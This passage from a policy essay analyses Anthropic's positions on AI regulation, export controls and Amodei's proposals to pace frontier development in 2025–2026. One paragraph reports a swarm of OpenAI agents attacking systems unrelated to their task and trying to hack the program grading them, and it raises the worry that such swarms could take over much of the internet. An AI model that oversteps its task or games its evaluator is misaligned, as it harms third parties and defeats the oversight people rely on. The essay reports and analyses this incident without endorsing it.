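The dates support his explanation. Mythos Preview appeared about twenty months after he told Newsom that serious misuse might be one to three years away. He had also thought prescriptive rules could make sense after two to three years, and the new proposal came just before then. Because he had said in advance what might change his mind, his explanation is more convincing than if he had first offered it in 2026. Others changed their minds too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in AI policy to the announcement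 of Mythos, most visibly among Trump officials who had dismissed the national security risks for months.

But Anthropic also objected in 2024 that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and this has changed less than the uncertainty about the danger. In the 2026 framework, Anthropic calls the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline and concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It partly avoids this problem by letting developers and evaluators choose the tests. California could have tried something similar in 2024 by keeping the power to intervene and dropping the detailed standards.

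Waiting also left governments less time to prepare. If Newsom had signed a stronger SB 1047, California officials would have had well over a year to hire staff and learn the work before Mythos appeared. Anthropic's approach depended on legislatures acting quickly once the evidence arrived, though Amodei already doubted that Congress would. The new evidence is a good reason to want stronger powers now, but it does not show that Anthropic was right to oppose them in 2024.

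### Federal law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI or overridden the states' laws. Trump had tried to restrain the states with an executive order a year earlier. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described the order as hitting California hardest, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws, though narrower ones than governors had earlier vetoed.

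The White House also asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined third-party audits with a three-year override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because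 its preemption was so broad.

The sponsors spent seven weeks on revisions and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. In July they introduced the revised version as the FRONTIER Act, which would require published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

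Senate negotiators discussed a bill closer to Anthropic's proposal. Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should test models and had published no text. Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

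By the end of September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won both chambers, and Smith thought the result could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

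### Did Anthropic weaken SB 1047 when it mattered?

The case against Anthropic is that it used its reputation for safety to weaken the strongest AI safety bill then close to becoming law. It asked legislators to remove the bill's new agency and limit enforcement before harm occurred, and they largely did. Even then, Anthropic gave the bill only lukewarm support. The company now wants a federal agency with some of the powers it had opposed in California, but no such agency exists.

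In Anthropic's defence, the amendments moved it from opposing the bill as written to cautiously favouring it, while OpenAI opposed the bill even after the changes. Amodei also argued that burdensome rules could discredit the idea of regulating catastrophic risk. Newsom's main stated objection was to a feature that Anthropic had left in place, so he would probably have vetoed a stronger bill too.

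Anthropic therefore probably did not cause the veto. But it helped remove the parts of the bill that it would later want at the federal level, and a firm endorsement from a leading developer would have made the veto harder to justify. Amodei himself said that serious misuse might be only a year away and that Congress was unlikely to act in time, so he had good reason to ask Newsom plainly to sign.

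### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favor, and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt startups. Anthropic does have the means to influence the rules, and Amodei wrote in June that it would put substantial money behind its proposals.

Some of the record fits the accusation. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California to require the kind of safety plan that Anthropic already had, and to let each company decide what went into its plan. It also asked legislators to drop a section requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models. That section had little to do with catastrophes, but Anthropic sells access to models and had an obvious interest in removing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that the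 strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic has to change little to comply with such laws, because it already does most of what they require.

The 2026 proposal fits the charge of regulatory capture less well. A company trying to capture its regulator would want broad preemption and protection from lawsuits, and Anthropic argues against both. It proposes penalties that rise with global revenue, so the largest companies would pay the most. The power to block a release would also apply to Anthropic, whose model is the main evidence of danger.

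Frazier's concern about new competitors still applies in part. A startup would be exempt, however much computing power it used, until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on AI research. Any company trying to catch up with Anthropic would probably reach the spending threshold long before it made a profit, and would then face the same duties with less money to meet them. That could help Anthropic even if its motives are sincere. Anthropic's proposal for pooled or public funding of evaluators would reduce the problem if governments also used the money to cover newer firms' costs.

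## How do Anthropic's leaders want to give governments more time?

Even if Congress passed Anthropic's framework, the new agency would need time to hire staff, and evaluators would need time to learn the work. Amodei hopes to gain that time through export controls and what he calls pacing. Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to certain countries, would keep Chinese AI companies behind American ones. Pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, would then use part of that lead for safety work. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses a passage of Amodei's September 2026 essay in which he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which would mean that a six-month lead allows a delay of at most six months.

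### The case for controlling chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged that DeepSeek's earlier model V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. That was roughly what he expected, because training a model of a given quality gets several times cheaper every year. Companies put the savings into training better models, so they keep buying more chips. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

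He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its talent and money to weapons. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies would have powerful AI alone for a while, and that lead might become permanent because AI can help build better AI. Smugglers could perhaps move tens of thousands of chips, but millions would be too many to hide. He therefore thought well-enforced export controls could decide the outcome, and he wanted to extend them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell in China.

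Earlier that month, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had answered the objection that foreign buyers would switch to Chinese chips. They wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that Huawei's chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

In his June 2025 testimony, Clark asked Congress to strengthen export controls on chips, stop smuggling through third countries and restrict exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also warned that without strong controls, the infrastructure for training AI could move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. He noted that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. This part of his case is weaker, because limits on selling chips to China would not bring factories back.

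Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the US government tightens the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China doesn't match a breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's government adopts AI faster than its rivals do. *2028* argues that such a close race would also be bad for safety, because companies would feel pressure to skip tests and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

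The paper attributes today's narrow gap to loopholes. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also use banned chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and have collected those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

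### What Washington allowed

American policy on chip sales has moved in both directions since Amodei wrote about DeepSeek.

| Date | Nvidia chip | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | The Biden administration restricts sales to China |
| October 2023 | A800, H800 | It restricts the slower versions that Nvidia had made for China |
| April 2025 | H20 | The Trump administration requires a licence, which halts sales |
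| July–August 2025 | H20 | It agrees to grant licences, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | H200 | Trump says he will allow sales to approved customers in return for 25% |
| January 2026 | H200 | The Commerce Department begins reviewing applications case by case |

The administration briefly banned sales of the H20 to China, as Amodei wanted, but later permitted sales of the H200, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated was almost six times as powerful. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling the H200 to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

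In November, Dario Amodei was still asking Congress to tighten export rules. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he backed three bills: the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported chips are; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt matching limits on chipmaking equipment.

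### Have the controls worked?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. By October he put Nvidia's share at zero. Huang would rather have Chinese developers depend on American hardware than have China build a chip industry that could later compete everywhere. Nvidia would profit from the policy he favours, just as Anthropic would from weaker Chinese competitors.

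Huang is right about the lost market, but Beijing caused some of the loss by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20 after the Trump administration agreed to license it. This means Beijing has already decided to build its own industry, and more American sales might not change its mind. Anthropic adds that China launched its main industrial chip programmes years before the controls.

So far those programmes have not closed the gap in hardware. The May paper cites a projection, based on the two companies' plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even a serious error in these figures would leave China far behind. Executives at leading Chinese labs also name the shortage of chips as a main constraint.

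The evidence on models is less favourable to Anthropic. Clark told Congress in June 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". In November Amodei wrote that American labs were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). These estimates are rough and used different methods, but they don't show the lead growing much while the gap in chips widened.

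Loopholes may explain this, as Anthropic says. But if Chinese companies can keep up through distillation and rented chips, stricter limits on chip sales alone will not produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Governments would also have to control remote access and stop distillation, which is harder because opening another account is easier than smuggling another server. The controls have probably kept China further behind than it would otherwise be, but it is only a forecast that they can double the lead by 2028.

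### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

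Amodei says he changed his mind because of the recent acceleration, which he attributes to recursive self-improvement, and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Researchers can study this kind of misbehavior in current models.

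He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The lead hoped for in the May paper was about that long, but the actual lead in November was at most half that. His plan for pacing therefore depends on export controls working better than they have so far, or on China slowing down too.

### Evaluators, competitors and rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps, which countries and companies need not take in order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate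 with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed at once to giving the evaluators access, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR. The following month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access, in a reply quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

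Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR is a nonprofit and cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model. METR's access still lets it catch a false claim, so the arrangement is better at exposing broken promises than at making Anthropic keep its promises.

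Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement between companies, because it restricts deals among competitors to limit what they produce. On September 18, less than a week after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statute would avoid much of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal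 with its rivals.

### The five principles of November

On November 30, Amodei published an outline for such a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
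3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government would block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The outline goes further than Anthropic's June framework, which focused on releasing models and how they are used afterwards. A company could do much of the dangerous work before release by using an unreleased model to build its successor. Amodei again asks for protection against arbitrary decisions. He had reason to, because in June the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

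The waiting period is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers would have to keep using the previous model for capabilities research until the end of April. The delay would slow their work only a little if the new model were slightly better at research, and far more if it were much better, which is also when people would most need time to examine it.

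### How much time has Anthropic bought?

Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. This is far below the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security, and over 100 more were following. The company says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them.

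Amodei wrote, "A six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. In a model from Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, a 14-day wait applied throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, even on the generous assumption that the rule covered every small improvement to a model.

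These forecasts are highly uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. But Amodei wants a year or two, and his waiting period would provide that only if the estimates were far too low. Most of that time would have to come from longer waits, which he would let an agency impose, or from his fifth principle.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that caution on this scale costs the company much.

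### Which number should set the limit?

A rule that blocks models above some level of capability requires a way to measure it. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

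Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each word that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, and scores have followed the scaling laws closely.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who helped discover the scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. The measure would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

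A regulator could make the test harder to game by keeping its passages secret, but that would not stop companies from gaining capability through reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still be one useful signal among several. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Such a cap would slow safe and dangerous research alike unless the rules exempted safety work.

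### Too much or too little?

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" after the September essay, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported it. Huang had opposed slowing down two days earlier, and Parekh writes that Washington called the idea a hoax. The White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord was a considerable change in tone, but it does not have the force of law.

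Some of Amodei's critics want far more. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. Mowshowitz supports most of the November proposals but objects to Anthropic's "Race to the Top", the strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. To lead, Anthropic has to keep building more powerful AI, which also speeds up everyone else. Amodei concedes this tension but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

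The critics also disagree about what a company should do alone. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if a global pause proves impossible, safety-minded companies should build up a lead and use it for alignment research at the last moment, when the most capable models can help. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts in practice to racing ahead on the assumption that one's own side is good. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a lab could stop training, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume if nobody followed. Anthropic's delay resembles a small version of Irving's proposal, but Anthropic's research continues and Amodei has not tied the length of the delay to what competitors do. Irving's proposal would test more directly whether a leading lab can persuade others to stop.

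### Can the United States compete with China and coordinate with it?

Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Anthropic argues in its May paper that a large American lead makes cooperation more likely because it gives Washington more influence. But the country that is behind may see an agreement to slow down as a way to keep it behind. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

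Some of the people whose cooperation Amodei would need also strongly distrust Anthropic. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake his skills within a year. Liu keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build it anyway, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Amodei gives much the same reasons for building AI, except that he is worried about China controlling it.

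The Cold War offers some support for negotiating with a rival while restricting its access to technology. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and later limited their nuclear arsenals, while the West continued to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The United States had far more warheads when the two sides set up the hotline, but they were closer to parity when they signed the first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972. A large lead may therefore be enough for simple precautions, but it may not be the best condition for agreeing on mutual limits.

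The results so far fit that pattern. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each side can benefit from a warning about a runaway system without trusting the other much or giving up any advantage. A joint slowdown would require both to accept inspections of their data centres or other proof of compliance. Toda's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes developing such checks through the United Nations, drawing on decades of arms control, because risks on this scale would cross the borders of a democratic alliance.

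China would also need a reason to agree. The United States could offer to relax some export controls in return for verified limits, but Amodei wants to keep the controls, and the extra chips would leave the United States worse off if China broke the deal. His position works for hotlines and exchanges of safety research. But he has not explained what China would gain from a joint slowdown beyond a lower risk of disaster, and that will persuade Beijing only if it fears uncontrolled AI more than remaining behind.
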